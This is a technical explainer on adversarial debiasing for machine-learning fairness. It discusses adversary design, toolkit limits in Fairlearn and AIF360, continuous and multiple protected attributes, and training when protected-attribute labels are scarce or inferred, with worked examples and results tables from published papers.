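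This adversary was meant to be able to learn any function of the true label and the final decision, but the formula falls slightly short. When $s$ is 0, as it is for a clear negative prediction, all three inputs are 0 and the adversary outputs $b$ whatever $Y$ is. In the paper's results after training, among people the model predicted to be low earners, women made up 39% of the actual low earners but only 16% of the actual high earners. Adding $Y$ as a fourth input would let the adversary tell these two groups apart. Despite this flaw, the model nearly equalised the error rates on Adult.

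### How large the adversary must be

Zhang and colleagues suggest that a very simple adversary is enough when $Y$ and $Z$ are discrete, however complex the main network is. They leave the continuous case open. When the adversary sees final decisions, a yes-or-no decision and a yes-or-no task label have only four combinations, so the best possible adversary is a table of four probabilities, whatever the size of the model that made the decision.

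A continuous score needs a slightly more complex adversary. Suppose everyone in group 0 has a score of 0.5, while half of group 1 has 0.2 and the other half has 0.8. The score identifies each person's group perfectly, but the two groups have the same average, so a logistic regression on the score can do no better than guess. With a cut-off of 0.6, the lender would approve half of group 1 and nobody in group 0, and this adversary would not detect the disparity. The five-number adversary would miss it too, because for a given task label its output can only rise or only fall with the score. An adversary with three hidden units can learn the pattern.

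For a hidden layer, the adversary's required size depends on how the layer encodes $Z$, which nobody knows in advance. A weaker adversary also gives a weaker guarantee. Zhang and colleagues point out that if the adversary can learn only linear functions, defeating it shows only that no linear relationship with $Z$ remains. Making the adversary bigger doesn't fully solve the problem, because a very accurate adversary can leave the main network with weak gradients.

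Common software uses very small adversaries. Fairlearn's two examples on the Adult dataset both use a three-unit adversary. The first has a main network with 50 hidden units and leaves a gap of 49 percentage points between men's and women's selection rates. The second has 200 hidden units in the main network, raises $\alpha$ and lowers the learning rate during training, and stops early if the results are good enough. It leaves a gap of 13 points. The adversary's size can't explain the difference, because it is the same in both.

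### How far "model-agnostic" goes

Zhang and colleagues call their method "model-agnostic", as long as the model is trained with a gradient-based method. This excludes ordinary decision trees. A tree sorts people by yes-or-no tests, such as whether income exceeds $40,000, and gives everyone in the same leaf the same prediction. Moving the $40,000 threshold by one dollar usually changes nobody's prediction, so the adversary has no useful gradient to send back.

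This gap is serious because many lenders and insurers work with tabular data, on which tree models do well. *OT-FairBoost* (Shilova, Sakho and colleagues, 2026) describes boosted trees as still highly competitive on such data when hardware is limited, and notes that only a few methods make them fair during training.

Boosting nevertheless offers a way to use an adversary. It builds a model from many small trees, one after another, and each new tree corrects the total score of those before it. The target for the new tree is the negative gradient of the loss with respect to each person's *score*, so boosting needs no gradient with respect to the trees' thresholds. Grari, Ruf and colleagues (2019), in *Fair Adversarial Gradient Tree Boosting*, add the adversary's gradient to this target:

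$$u_i = r_i - \lambda\, t_i$$

For person $i$, $r_i$ is the change in score that would lower the task loss, $t_i$ is the change that would lower the adversary's loss, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the fairness term. The algorithm fits the next tree to the values $u_i$, chooses that tree's weight, and then updates the adversary by backpropagation on the new scores. The adversary is an ordinary neural network that receives the predicted probability, along with $Y$ if the goal is equalised odds rather than demographic parity.

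Take the borrower from the earlier training step, who belongs to group 1, repaid the loan and has a predicted repayment probability of 0.8. With the logarithmic loss, $r = 1 - 0.8 = 0.2$, so the task loss calls for a higher score. Suppose the adversary is a logistic regression with a weight of 2 on the probability, and gives a 0.7 chance that the borrower is in group 1. Then

$$t = (1-0.7) \times 2 \times 0.8 \times (1-0.8) = 0.096$$

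With $\lambda = 1$, the next tree's target is 0.104, about half of what it would be without the adversary. With $\lambda = 3$ it is −0.088, so the next tree should lower the borrower's score.

Grari and colleagues tested this on four datasets and report higher accuracy than competing methods at the same level of fairness. *General Post-Processing Framework for Fairness Adjustment of Machine Learning Models* (2025) also used an adversary with boosted trees, with XGBoost for the trees and logistic regression for the adversary. It notes that boosted trees have a disadvantage because a finished tree stays fixed, whereas a neural network can update all its weights throughout training. If the adversary detects a new pattern late in training, only later trees can compensate for it. Boosted trees also have no hidden layer, so the adversary has to take the model's output as its input.

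Shilova and colleagues object that the result is fair only to the extent that the adversary can detect dependence on the protected attribute, and that the method gives no direct control over the gap between groups. Both objections also apply to neural networks. Their own method needs no adversary and penalises the distance between the groups' score distributions.

The term "model-agnostic" is therefore accurate for neural networks and other models that learn by gradients, at least when the adversary takes the model's output as its input. It also applies to boosted trees if the algorithm is modified. It does not apply to a single decision tree or to a random forest, which grows its trees independently instead of using each new tree to correct the earlier ones. It also does not apply to a finished model that the developer cannot retrain.

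### What the software accepts

A method's software can be much more restrictive than its mathematics. Fairlearn accepts almost any network that the user writes in PyTorch or TensorFlow, the two main programming libraries for neural networks, but the main network and the adversary must use the same library. The input must be a table of numbers, so the user must first convert columns such as occupation. For some tables, Fairlearn's developers found networks with one hidden layer easier to train than deeper ones.

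Fairlearn's guide says it is "very important" that the last layer has no activation function, such as a sigmoid, because the software converts raw scores into probabilities itself. Yet the guide's second example ends its main network with a sigmoid. Under the guide's formulas, this would apply the sigmoid twice and keep every probability between 0.50 and 0.73. The guide also states that the software predicts 1 whenever the raw score is at least 0. A sigmoid's output is always positive, so the example would predict 1 for everyone. Its printed results include both predictions, so the documented threshold cannot have produced them. Anyone who copies the example should check the range of its outputs.

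For simple cases, the user can instead give Fairlearn a short list, such as 50 units followed by an activation function. Fairlearn then works out the sizes of the input and output layers from the data and sets the final activation.

AIF360, another open-source fairness toolkit, doesn't accept the user's network. Its source code builds a main network with one hidden layer and one output, and its documentation lists only one architecture setting, the number of hidden units, which is 200 by default. With 100 input columns, the default main network has 20,401 adjustable numbers. The code also fixes the adversary, which is the five-number design described above.

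The code always gives the adversary the true task label, so the training aims for equalised odds. The documentation doesn't mention this and describes an adversary that determines the protected attribute "from the predictions", which sounds like demographic parity. A user who wants demographic parity would have to change the code or choose another toolkit.

*BiMi Sheets* (Defrance, Bied and colleagues, 2025) examines how well fairness toolkits document such limits. Fairlearn's user guide states which models its adversarial method supports, but readers need advanced knowledge of the field to work this out for AIF360. Defrance and colleagues consider model compatibility an important practical constraint because it determines whether a method fits into an organisation's existing system.

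### Two recent designs that use a hidden layer

*FairITR* recommends one of several treatments to each person and aims to recommend each treatment at the same rate in both groups. For $K$ treatments, its main network has $K-1$ outputs. The experiments covered a heart procedure (two options), marketing emails (three) and stroke drugs (four), so the networks had one, two and three outputs. Their last hidden layers had 64, 32 and 32 units.

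The adversary takes the activations of the last hidden layer as input. According to the paper, this layer has more dimensions than the output, which gives training more freedom to remove protected information while keeping what is useful for choosing a treatment. This is plausible, but the paper doesn't test the same adversary on the output, so its experiments don't show that the hidden layer works better.

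The proof assumes the best possible adversary, but the experiments use a linear classifier. As in the example with scores of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, such a classifier can't tell the two groups apart once their averages match, even if their distributions differ. *FairITR* adds a second fairness penalty, on the covariance between each output and the protected attribute, in case adversarial training is unstable, but this penalty also compares averages.

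Even so, the method worked fairly well. Its measure of unfairness is half the sum of the gaps in treatment rates, which for two treatments is the demographic parity gap. This was 1.2 percentage points for the heart procedure, 3.7 for the stroke drugs and 4.8 for the emails. A competing method that first learns a fair representation and then chooses treatments scored 2.6, 5.8 and 3.1. On the email and stroke data, either fairness term alone reduced unfairness and the two together reduced it most, while the average treatment outcome was less than 1% worse than with neither.

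*Personalized Pricing in Social Networks with Individual and Group Fairness Considerations* (Chen, Qian and colleagues, 2025) uses a graph neural network to represent each customer by combining their data with their friends' data. A final layer turns this representation into a price, and an adversary tries to predict gender from the same representation. The paper proves that if the representations have the same distribution for men and women, so do the prices, whatever pricing layer follows. The design worked with three kinds of graph network and with an ordinary network that ignores friendships, since each produces one vector per customer that the adversary can take as input. The paper shares three of its four authors with *FairITR*, so the similar designs are not independent evidence for attaching the adversary to a hidden layer.

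The experiments used real profiles from Pokec, a Slovak social network, with simulated willingness to pay. Chen and colleagues wanted the difference between men's and women's average prices to be at most 0.5. They tested the adversary with and without a direct penalty on that difference:

| Fairness terms in training | Price gap, first network | Price gap, second network |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 5.80 | 1.65 |
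| Adversary only | 3.41 | 1.03 |
| Direct penalty only | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Both | 0.16 | 0.14 |

The adversary alone removed only about 40% of the gap and missed the target on both networks, while the direct penalty alone met it on both. The comparison favours the penalty, which penalises exactly the quantity in the table, whereas the adversary is meant to make the whole distribution of prices the same. But the proof implies that the gap would be zero if the adversarial game reached its optimum, and training with the adversary alone ended far from that optimum. Using both terms instead of neither reduced profit by about 2% on the first network and 1% on the second.

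## Which kinds of task label and protected label the method can handle

Most of the examples so far have had two outcomes and two groups, but Zhang and colleagues claim that their method assumes nothing about either label, so it should apply "without modification" whether $Y$ and $Z$ are discrete or continuous. Their experiments partly support this. The Adult test had a yes-or-no task label and two sexes, while the word-analogy test used continuous labels, with a word vector as $Y$ and its gender component as $Z$. The exception is equal opportunity, which they define only for discrete task labels.

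### Outputs and losses for each kind of label

The training updates need only two losses with gradients. Zhang and colleagues left the choice of losses open, so Fairlearn picks them according to the type of label. For the adversary, this gives:

| Protected attribute | Adversary's output | Loss for one person |
|---|---|---|
| Two values | One score $s$, converted to a probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-s})$ | $-\ln p$ if $Z=1$, $-\ln(1-p)$ if $Z=0$ |
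| $k$ categories | $k$ scores, converted to probabilities $p_j = e^{s_j}/\sum_l e^{s_l}$ | $-\ln p_j$, where $j$ is the person's category |
| Continuous | One number $s$ | $(s-Z)^2$ |

The main network's loss follows the same rules, with $Y$ in place of $Z$. The loss of an adversary that has learned nothing also depends on the type of label. It is about 0.69 for two equal-sized groups, 1.61 for five, and the variance of $Z$ for a continuous attribute.

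The two networks can use losses from different rows of the table. *Toward Equitable Recovery* (2025) predicts flood damage in Bangladesh with a squared-error task loss, while its adversary uses the loss for $k$ categories. In *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026), the main network estimates age, the task label, from biological samples, and the adversary predicts categories such as sex and tissue type.

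Fairlearn infers the type of a label from how the user has stored it. It treats integers or text with two distinct values as binary, those with more as categories, and decimal numbers as continuous. According to its guide, it treats protected attributes "similarly". Ages stored as whole numbers from 18 to 90 would therefore become 73 unrelated categories. If the adversary gave a 34-year-old's true age a probability of 0.1, its loss would be the same whether it put the remaining 0.9 on 35 or on 80. It would also have to learn about each age from the few people who are exactly that old.

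Storing five race categories as the decimals 0.0 to 4.0 is the opposite mistake. Under the same rule, the adversary would predict a number on a meaningless scale. Users can avoid both problems by storing categories as text and continuous attributes as decimals.

### Versions limited to two groups or two outcomes

Defrance and colleagues list AIF360's version as a method for binary classification on tabular data. Their information sheet also gives its goal as demographic parity, as AIF360's documentation suggests, but the code is designed for equalised odds.

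It is often hard to find out which protected attributes a method accepts. Defrance and colleagues checked the documentation of 20 methods from five toolkits. The documentation for 13 methods did not clearly state the accepted types and gave examples only with binary attributes. The adversarial methods in AIF360 and Fairlearn were among the seven with better documentation.

LAFTR, the method that Madras and colleagues proposed in 2018, is restricted by its mathematics. Both $Y$ and $Z$ must be 0 or 1. If $\hat{z}_i$ is the adversary's output for person $i$, and the two groups have $n_0$ and $n_1$ members, the adversary maximises

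$$1 - \frac{1}{n_0}\sum_{i:\,Z_i=0} |\hat{z}_i - 0| \;-\; \frac{1}{n_1}\sum_{i:\,Z_i=1} |\hat{z}_i - 1|$$

The formula averages the errors within each group first, so a small group counts as much as a large one. For equalised odds, it uses four averages, one for each combination of group and task label, and starts from 2 instead of 1.

Suppose a lender approves 60% of one group and 20% of the other. The best adversary that receives only the decision scores 0.4, whatever the groups' sizes. With the logarithmic loss, the same gap lowers the best adversary's loss by 0.086 if the groups are equally large, but by only 0.030 if the second group is a tenth of the population. Training would therefore push the main network less strongly to close the gap when the disadvantaged group is small. Madras and colleagues found that their loss gave a better trade-off than the logarithmic one on Adult when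 they required small gaps. They also warn that this loss can be difficult to optimise with gradients.

The proof that this score limits the gap in approval rates uses an adversary that guesses the group by copying or reversing the main network's decision. A yes-or-no decision has only two values, so this adversary can't distinguish between, say, five groups. With more than two groups, the error $|\hat{z}_i - Z_i|$ would also depend on how the groups were numbered.

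The idea can be extended to more than two groups by giving the adversary one output per group and scoring it by the sum of its accuracies on all the groups, minus 1. An adversary that only ever guesses group A or group B can score the gap between those two, so the best adversary's score is at least as large as the largest gap between any pair. But with five groups the score can be as high as 4, while no gap exceeds 1, so this upper bound on the gap may be very loose.

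### Tasks with many classes

When the task has many classes, equalised odds requires predictions to be independent of the protected label within every class, so the adversary must take each person's class into account. Suppose one hidden value is +1 for female nurses and −1 for male nurses, but −1 for female surgeons and +1 for male surgeons. If all four groups are equally large, a linear adversary that doesn't receive the profession can't predict sex from this value better than chance. Adding the profession as an input doesn't help, because it only gives the adversary a separate constant for each profession, and the hidden value still has the same weight in both. Separate adversaries for each profession would identify everyone's sex, but each would learn from only one profession's data.

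Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2022), in *Towards Equal Opportunity Fairness through Adversarial Learning*, designed a compromise. Before the representation $h$ reaches the adversary, it passes through one small network that all classes share and another that belongs to the person's own class $y$:

$$h^a = m_{\text{shared}}(h) + m_y(h)$$

The adversary predicts the protected attribute from the sum $h^a$. The shared network can learn patterns that hold in every class, and each class's own network can learn the exceptions. Training uses gradient reversal. Han and colleagues apply the condition to every class, which makes it equalised odds, although the paper's title refers to equal opportunity.

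The design was tested on two tasks. The first was classifying tweets as happy or sad, with race, inferred from the style of English, as the protected label. The second was identifying which of 28 professions a biography describes. The protected label for that task combined gender with whether the person's country was wealthy, which gave four groups.

The table compares the fairest models that lost at most 5% of accuracy on development data, with results averaged over five runs. The fairness score is 100 minus a measure of how much the groups' rates of correct classification differ within each class.

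| Adversary | Tweets: accuracy | Tweets: fairness | Professions: accuracy | Professions: fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3 | 61.2 | 81.5 | 55.5 |
| Doesn't receive the class | 68.1 | 92.9 | 77.2 | 62.0 |
| Class as an extra input | 67.9 | 93.7 | 77.6 | 59.9 |
| One adversary per class | 68.3 | 95.3 | 77.6 | 65.5 |
| Shared and class-specific networks | 70.3 | 95.2 | 77.6 | 63.7 |

In this table, one adversary per class was slightly fairer on both tasks than the design by Han and colleagues. The standard deviations of the fairness scores were between 1.2 and 4.6 points, however, so five runs are too few to rank the two. Han and colleagues conclude that their design clearly beats one adversary per class, based on a measure that combines accuracy and fairness, averaged over both tasks and two limits on lost accuracy. The new design's clearest advantage was its steadier accuracy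 on the tweets, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, against about 10 for each of the other three adversaries.

Size alone doesn't explain the tweet results. An adversary that had more parameters than the new design but didn't receive the class reached a fairness score of only 92.0. The new design adds a network for each class, so its adversary had about 0.5 million parameters for two classes and 5.1 million for 28.

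More classes also mean fewer examples of each. The training data had 72,578 biographies with both protected labels, but the 28 professions and four groups make 112 combinations, and the published percentages imply that 12 of these had fewer than 25 biographies each. Only about two biographies described female rappers from outside the wealthy countries.

### What is lost when age becomes a category

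The simplest way to handle a continuous attribute is to divide it into bands. Madras and colleagues did this with hospital patients, whom they split into those above and below 70. The split hides any differences within a band. Take a lender with equally many applicants in four age bands:

| Age | 20–29 | 30–39 | 40–49 | 50–59 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 30% | 70% | 70% | 30% |

If the adversary knows only whether an applicant is under 40, it sees a 50% approval rate on both sides and finds nothing wrong. Yet every band's rate is 20 points from the overall average. Generalised demographic parity, a measure for continuous attributes, captures this by averaging the distance between the mean prediction at each age and the overall mean:

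$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}_Z\,\big|\,\mathbb{E}[\hat{Y} \mid Z] - \mathbb{E}[\hat{Y}]\,\big|$$

Kong, Kim and Kim (2025), in *Fair Representation Learning for Continuous Sensitive Attributes*, found a similar problem on real data. They split a continuous attribute into two bands and applied three methods made for two groups, including LAFTR. On Adult, where the attribute was age, $\Delta$ stopped falling.

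Narrower bands hide fewer differences between the people within them, but each band contains fewer people. Kong and colleagues tested different numbers of bands with a method that has no adversary and penalises differences between the bands' representations. The method stopped improving beyond 10 bands on Adult and beyond three on a dataset of about 2,000 US communities. They didn't try LAFTR with many bands because they considered training an adversary for each band slow and unstable. That objection doesn't apply to a single adversary with one output per band, like Fairlearn's, which still has few examples of each band to learn from.

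Kong and colleagues' own method does not divide age into bands. For each person, it uses everyone else's representations to estimate the distribution at that person's age, giving more weight to people of a similar age, and compares that estimate with the overall distribution. It balanced accuracy and fairness better than the methods with two bands. It also beat an adversary that predicted the continuous attribute directly, although Kong and colleagues had built that adversary themselves as an ad hoc adaptation of Zhang and colleagues' method.

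### Why a squared-error adversary can miss a pattern

An adversary that predicts exact age with a squared-error loss does best by predicting the average age of people with a given score, $\mathbb{E}[Z \mid \hat{Y}]$. If that average is the same for every score, the adversary can't do better than predicting the overall average age, even if the spread of ages differs between scores.

Suppose half of a lender's applicants are 45, a quarter are 20 and a quarter are 70. The lender gives a high score to all the 45-year-olds and a low score to everyone else. The average age is 45 in both score groups, so the adversary predicts 45 for everyone, and its loss equals the variance of age, as it would with no input. But the score shows exactly who is 45, and an adversary with three age categories would detect this.

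In *Learning Unbiased Representations via Rényi Minimization*, Grari, El Hajouji and colleagues (2020) argue that Zhang and colleagues' method with a squared-error adversary can reach its training optimum while the prediction still depends on a continuous protected attribute $Z$. The problem doesn't arise when $Z$ is 0 or 1, because the average of such a variable determines its whole distribution.

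Zhang and colleagues' proof extends to continuous attributes, but it requires an adversary that can learn the whole distribution of $Z$ for each prediction. They treat squared error as equivalent to predicting a bell curve with a fixed width, so only the curve's centre can change with the score. An adversary that also predicted the width would succeed in the example above, since people with high scores are all the same age.

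### Measures of dependence as the adversary's goal

Another remedy is to give the adversary a different goal. Grari, Ruf and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness-Aware Neural Réyni Minimization for Continuous Features*, use the Hirschfeld-Gebelein-Rényi (HGR) maximal correlation. This is the highest correlation that any transformations $f$ and $g$ of the two variables can achieve:

$$\text{HGR}(\hat{Y}, Z) = \sup_{f,\,g}\ \text{corr}\big(f(\hat{Y}),\, g(Z)\big)$$

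It is 0 only if the variables are independent, and its maximum is 1. In the example with three ages, letting $g$ be the distance from 45 makes the correlation perfect.

The adversary consists of two networks, one for $f$ and one for $g$. Each training step updates their weights to raise the correlation between their outputs on a batch of data, and updates the main network's weights to lower its task loss plus $\lambda$ times that correlation. The 2020 paper applies the same adversary to a hidden layer, and proves that a squared-error adversary finds what this one would find if $g$ had to be linear.

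The 2019 paper reports tests on three real datasets, with demographic parity as the goal:

| Task and protected attribute | HGR, before → after | Squared error, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Motor insurance claims, driver's age | 0.20 → 0.07 | 0.945 → 0.971 |
| Child poverty by census tract, share of women | 0.21 → 0.06 | 0.274 → 0.526 |
| Violent crime by community, share of an ethnic group | 0.73 → 0.36 | 0.384 → 0.781 |

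The insurance model became much less dependent on age, while its error rose by only about 3%. On the other two datasets, the error roughly doubled, and the crime model still had a substantial HGR correlation of 0.36. Other methods of estimating HGR gave 0.10 and 0.17, so the measure is uncertain on a dataset with only 1,994 communities.

Kong and colleagues object that nobody knows how to estimate the HGR accurately for continuous attributes. The 2020 paper proves that the networks' estimate approaches the true value as the dataset grows, but doesn't show how close it is for a dataset of a given size. The networks also tend to miss some of the dependence because they can't represent every transformation.

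The 2019 paper also adapts fairness criteria to continuous task labels such as insurance costs. Under demographic parity, average premiums would be the same at every age. If young drivers claim more, older drivers would pay more than their claims cost. "Equalised residuals" instead requires the prediction *error* to be independent of age, so premiums can follow costs as long as no age group is systematically overcharged. The adversary is therefore trained on the error $\hat{Y} - Y$ instead of the prediction $\hat{Y}$.

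### Several protected attributes at once

A developer who wants to protect sex, race and age together can treat every combination as a separate group. With 2 sexes, 5 race categories and 4 age bands, that makes 40 groups, which average 25 people each in a dataset of 1,000. Equalised odds with a yes-or-no task label splits each group in two, making 80 groups that average 12.5 people.

Small groups differ a great deal by chance. If a lender approved each applicant with a probability of 50%, the highest and lowest approval rates among 40 groups of 25 applicants would typically be more than 40 percentage points apart. An adversary can learn these chance differences, and training then pushes the main network to remove them even though they don't exist in the wider population.

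The alternative is to protect each attribute separately, with one adversary per attribute or one adversary with a set of outputs for each. The 1,000 people then provide an average of 500 examples per sex, 200 per race category and 250 per age band. Defrance and colleagues call these "parallel" attributes and point out that protecting them separately gives weaker protection than treating every combination as a group. For example, a lender could have equal approval rates for both sexes and both age groups by approving all young women and older men and rejecting all young men and older women.

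In Fairlearn, a user can protect the combinations by joining the columns into one text label, such as "female, Black, 30–39", which the software would treat as one of 40 categories. Han and colleagues' four groups in the profession task were also combinations, and even their fairest models for that task had much larger gaps than those for the tweets. But the profession task also had 14 times as many classes, so the number of groups may not explain the larger gaps.

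The adversary in *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* predicts sex, tissue type, data series and measurement platform from one representation. Stronger adversarial training at first reduced the differences between tissues, but beyond a certain strength it also removed useful biological information and could make the results more variable.

Kong and colleagues leave mixtures of continuous and categorical attributes to future work. They think it would be too strict to require similar distributions for every combination of several attributes. The HGR adversary can already handle several attributes together, since $g$ can be a function of both sex and exact age. Using exact age makes age bands unnecessary, but $g$ is still trained on very few people with rare combinations.

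## How many protected-attribute labels are needed, and what to do without them

Many datasets don't record people's sex, race or age, often because people keep such facts private. *Say No to the Discrimination* (Dai and Wang, 2020) cites a survey in which only 14% of teenage Facebook users made their full profiles public. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) notes that some people, fearing discrimination, hide their gender when they apply for jobs in a field dominated by the other gender. The people whose labels are missing may therefore differ from those who disclosed the information.

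### Labels for training, tuning and prediction

Training the adversary requires protected-attribute labels. The developer also needs them to choose $\alpha$, decide when to stop training, and measure the remaining gap in the finished model.

At prediction time, the main network needs the protected-attribute label only if that attribute is one of its inputs. If it isn't, a lender can score new applicants without asking their race.

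The usual procedure requires both $Y$ and $Z$ for every training example, because each step computes both losses from the same batch of people. But the task loss uses only $Y$. The adversary's loss uses only $Z$ if the goal is demographic parity, and $Z$ and $Y$ if it is equalised odds. The two losses can therefore come from different people, as long as everyone's data passes through the same encoder. If $D$ is the set of people with task labels and $S$ is the set with protected labels, the objective becomes

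$$\min_W \max_U \; \Big[ \sum_{i \in D} L_P(i) \;-\; \alpha \sum_{j \in S} L_A(j) \Big]$$

The sets can be identical, overlap or have nobody in common.

### How small the labelled sample can be

In *Data Decisions and Theoretical Implications when Adversarially Learning Fair Representations*, Beutel, Chen and colleagues (2017) tested versions of $S$ with only 500 to 4,000 people, averaging 10 runs for each setting. They used the Adult income task, with gender as the protected attribute. The main network had one hidden layer of 128 units, and the adversary took that layer's output as its input, with gradient reversal between them. The two networks were trained on separate streams of data, in batches of 32, and the adversary's stream came from $S$.

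Without an adversary, accuracy was 82.3% and the demographic parity gap was 19.1 percentage points. In most cases, 500 labelled people, or 1.5% of the training data, were enough to improve fairness noticeably. Because both streams used the same batch size, training used each of those 500 people about 6,400 times, compared with about 100 times for each person in the main stream. A large adversary might memorise so few people instead of learning a general pattern.

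The figure of 500 also leaves out the labels used to measure fairness, which can require many more labels than training does. Beutel and colleagues measured it on 8,140 other people whose gender they knew. With 500 test labels, 250 per group, a developer could measure a gap in approval rates only to within about 9 percentage points either way (a 95% margin, with rates near 50%). A margin of 2 points would take about 4,800 people per group. Measuring equal opportunity takes even more, because only people with the chosen task label count.

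### Who should be in the sample

Beutel and colleagues found that the adversary worked much better when the sample had equal numbers of men and women than when it was two-thirds men, like the full dataset. Fairness improved more and varied less between runs, although accuracy fell further. But building a balanced sample can require many more labels. If a group makes up 5% of the population, finding 250 of its members means labelling about 5,000 randomly chosen people.

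The mix of task labels in the sample affects which fairness criterion the training enforces. As with Zhang and colleagues' rule for equal opportunity, a sample of only high earners should promote equal opportunity for high earners, and likewise for low earners. In the experiments, each of these samples helped most with the gap within its own income group. A sample with equal numbers of high and low earners improved every measure.

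Beutel and colleagues say that training the adversary on a sample with both kinds of earner leads to demographic parity. This is guaranteed only if the sample has the same proportions as the population. The earlier lender approves 80% of people who would repay and 20% of those who would not, in both groups. Its overall approval rates are 56% for group A and 38% for group B, because a larger share of group A would repay. In a sample with equal numbers from all four combinations of group and repayment, the approval rate is 50% in both groups. An adversary trained on the decisions in that sample would have nothing to correct, despite the 18-point gap in the population.

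### Borrowing labels from another dataset

Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2021), in *Decoupling Adversarial Training for Fair NLP*, applied the same separation to text. They first hid most of the protected labels in two collections of tweets. One was for the happy-or-sad task described earlier, with race inferred from dialect, and the other was for detecting hate speech, with the author's age group as the protected label. They measured the gap in true positive rates between groups.

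| Task | Tweets with protected labels | Compared with labelling every training tweet |
|---|---|---|
| Happy or sad | 10,000 of 100,000 | Almost the same |
| Happy or sad | 1,000 of 100,000 | Still reduces the gap, but costs more accuracy |
| Hate speech | About 3,100 of 31,000 | Almost the same |
| Hate speech | About 31 of 31,000 | Close |

The last result is surprising, since an adversary can't learn much about how age affects writing from 31 tweets. The way the researchers chose $\alpha$ may partly explain it. They reported models with $\alpha$ near the value that gave the smallest gap on separate development data, which had age labels for about 6,700 tweets. Tuning therefore used more than 200 times as many protected labels as training.

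Han and colleagues also trained the happy-or-sad model using race labels only from the hate-speech tweets. The balance between accuracy and fairness was worse than with 1,000 labels from its own dataset, but better than replacing some predictions at random. Some models roughly halved the gap between dialects with little loss of accuracy, even though the borrowed labels recorded whether a tweet's author was white, not which dialect the tweet used.

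A second attempt at borrowing labels from another dataset did less well. The main network learned to identify parts of speech from 13,500 sentences, and the adversary learned from 156,500 product reviews labeled with the reviewers' ages. A random selection of reviews brought no clear improvement. Selecting reviews by how easy it was to predict the reviewer's age cut the accuracy gap between age groups from 1.74 points to 1.57 at best. With only 600 test sentences, that difference is too small to be good evidence of an improvement.

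If the borrowed data has no task labels, adversarial training can't target equalised odds. It can only make the representation independent of the protected attribute among the people in that data, who may differ from those the model will serve.

Han and colleagues point out that when a method needs few labels, developers can rely entirely on characteristics that people report themselves. This avoids guessing people's characteristics, but those who volunteer the information may not be typical of their groups.

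### Estimating the missing labels

Another approach is to predict the missing labels. Dai and Wang's FairGNN does this for graph neural networks. People tend to befriend others like themselves, so a few known labels reveal a good deal about everyone else. Training works as follows:

1. A separate graph network, the estimator, learns to predict the protected attribute from the people whose labels are known.
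2. The estimator gives everyone else a probability of belonging to each group.
3. The adversary tries to predict these known or estimated labels from the main network's last hidden layer, and the main network learns to prevent it.
4. As in *FairITR*, an extra penalty reduces the covariance between the predictions and the labels.

The largest test involved predicting the field of work of 67,797 users of the social network Pokec, with region as the protected attribute. Training used 500 labels for field of work and 200 for region.

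| Model | Accuracy | Demographic parity gap | Equal opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph network | 70.4% | 9.1 points | 8.4 points |
| The same with FairGNN | 70.1% | 0.5 points | 0.8 points |
| Ordinary network | 65.3% | 3.8 points | 2.2 points |
| Ordinary network with Zhang and colleagues' method | 65.2% | 1.9 points | 1.9 points |

Both methods in the table used estimated labels. The ordinary network's lower accuracy comes from ignoring friendships, not from the adversary.

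With the estimator, 200 labels worked about as well as 3,000. When Dai and Wang removed it and used only the 200 known labels, the parity gap was much larger. Beutel and colleagues needed only 500 labels and no estimator, so the number required evidently depends on the data and the network. The 200 labels are again only those used for training. Dai and Wang set aside a quarter of the users with both labels for validation and half for testing.

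### What errors in inferred labels do

Dai and Wang prove that inferred labels can be enough even when many are wrong. Let $\hat{Z}$ be the inferred group, and suppose that within each true group, the errors are unrelated to the main network's predictions. Then

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid \hat{Z}=1) - P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid \hat{Z}=0) = (a-b)\,\big[P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Z=1) - P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Z=0)\big]$$

where $a$ is the share of people labelled 1 who really are in group 1, and $b$ is the share of people labelled 0 who are. If the estimator is better than random, $a$ and $b$ differ, so closing the gap between the inferred groups also closes the true gap. Their proof covers the whole representation.

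Errors still weaken the adversary. With two equal groups and labels that are right 80% of the time in each, $a-b$ is 0.6, so a true gap of 20 points appears as 12. The best adversary's loss is then only about 0.007 lower than that of guessing, compared with about 0.020 with correct labels. Training therefore needs a larger $\alpha$ for the same effect.

The assumption about errors is strong. Dai and Wang consider it generally true because the estimator and the main network share no weights. But both networks receive the same data about each person, so the estimator's errors can still be related to the predictions.

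Suppose a lender infers each applicant's group from where they live. Group A makes up 80% of Area 1 and 20% of Area 2, so the lender labels everyone in Area 1 as A and everyone in Area 2 as B. The table shows approvals before and after training against an adversary that uses these labels.

| | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area 1, before | 100 of 160 | 15 of 40 | 115 of 200 |
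| Area 2, before | 25 of 40 | 60 of 160 | 85 of 200 |
| Area 1, after | 88 of 160 | 12 of 40 | 100 of 200 |
| Area 2, after | 28 of 40 | 72 of 160 | 100 of 200 |

Training has raised approval rates in Area 2 by 7.5 points and lowered them by the same amount in Area 1. The areas now have equal rates, so the adversary can do no better than chance. But the true gap between groups A and B has only fallen from 25 points to 16. Before training, where people lived made no difference to their approval rate within each group, so the assumption held. Training broke the assumption because it equalized the areas' rates by making approval depend on area.

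Inferred labels can also exaggerate a gap. If the lender approved 60% of people in Area 1 and 40% in Area 2, regardless of group, the measured gap would be 20 points but the true gap would be 12. Wang and colleagues warn that a weak proxy can lead to both kinds of error.

FairGNN's results suggest that the damage can be small in practice. When Dai and Wang switched to an estimator that ignored friendships, the estimator's AUC fell from 0.80 to 0.69, but the parity gap on the Pokec data grew only slightly. However, they assumed that all the known labels were correct, and left for future work the problem of users who enter a false gender to protect their privacy.

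### Reweighting without any group labels

Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning*, use an adversary that never predicts the protected attribute. It receives a person's inputs $x$ and task label $y$, and learns to give more weight to the kinds of people for whom the main network has a high loss. The main network then minimises the weighted loss:

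$$\min_W \max_U \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda(x_i,y_i)\, L_P(i), \qquad \lambda(x_i,y_i) = 1 + n\,\frac{f_U(x_i,y_i)}{\sum_k f_U(x_k,y_k)}$$

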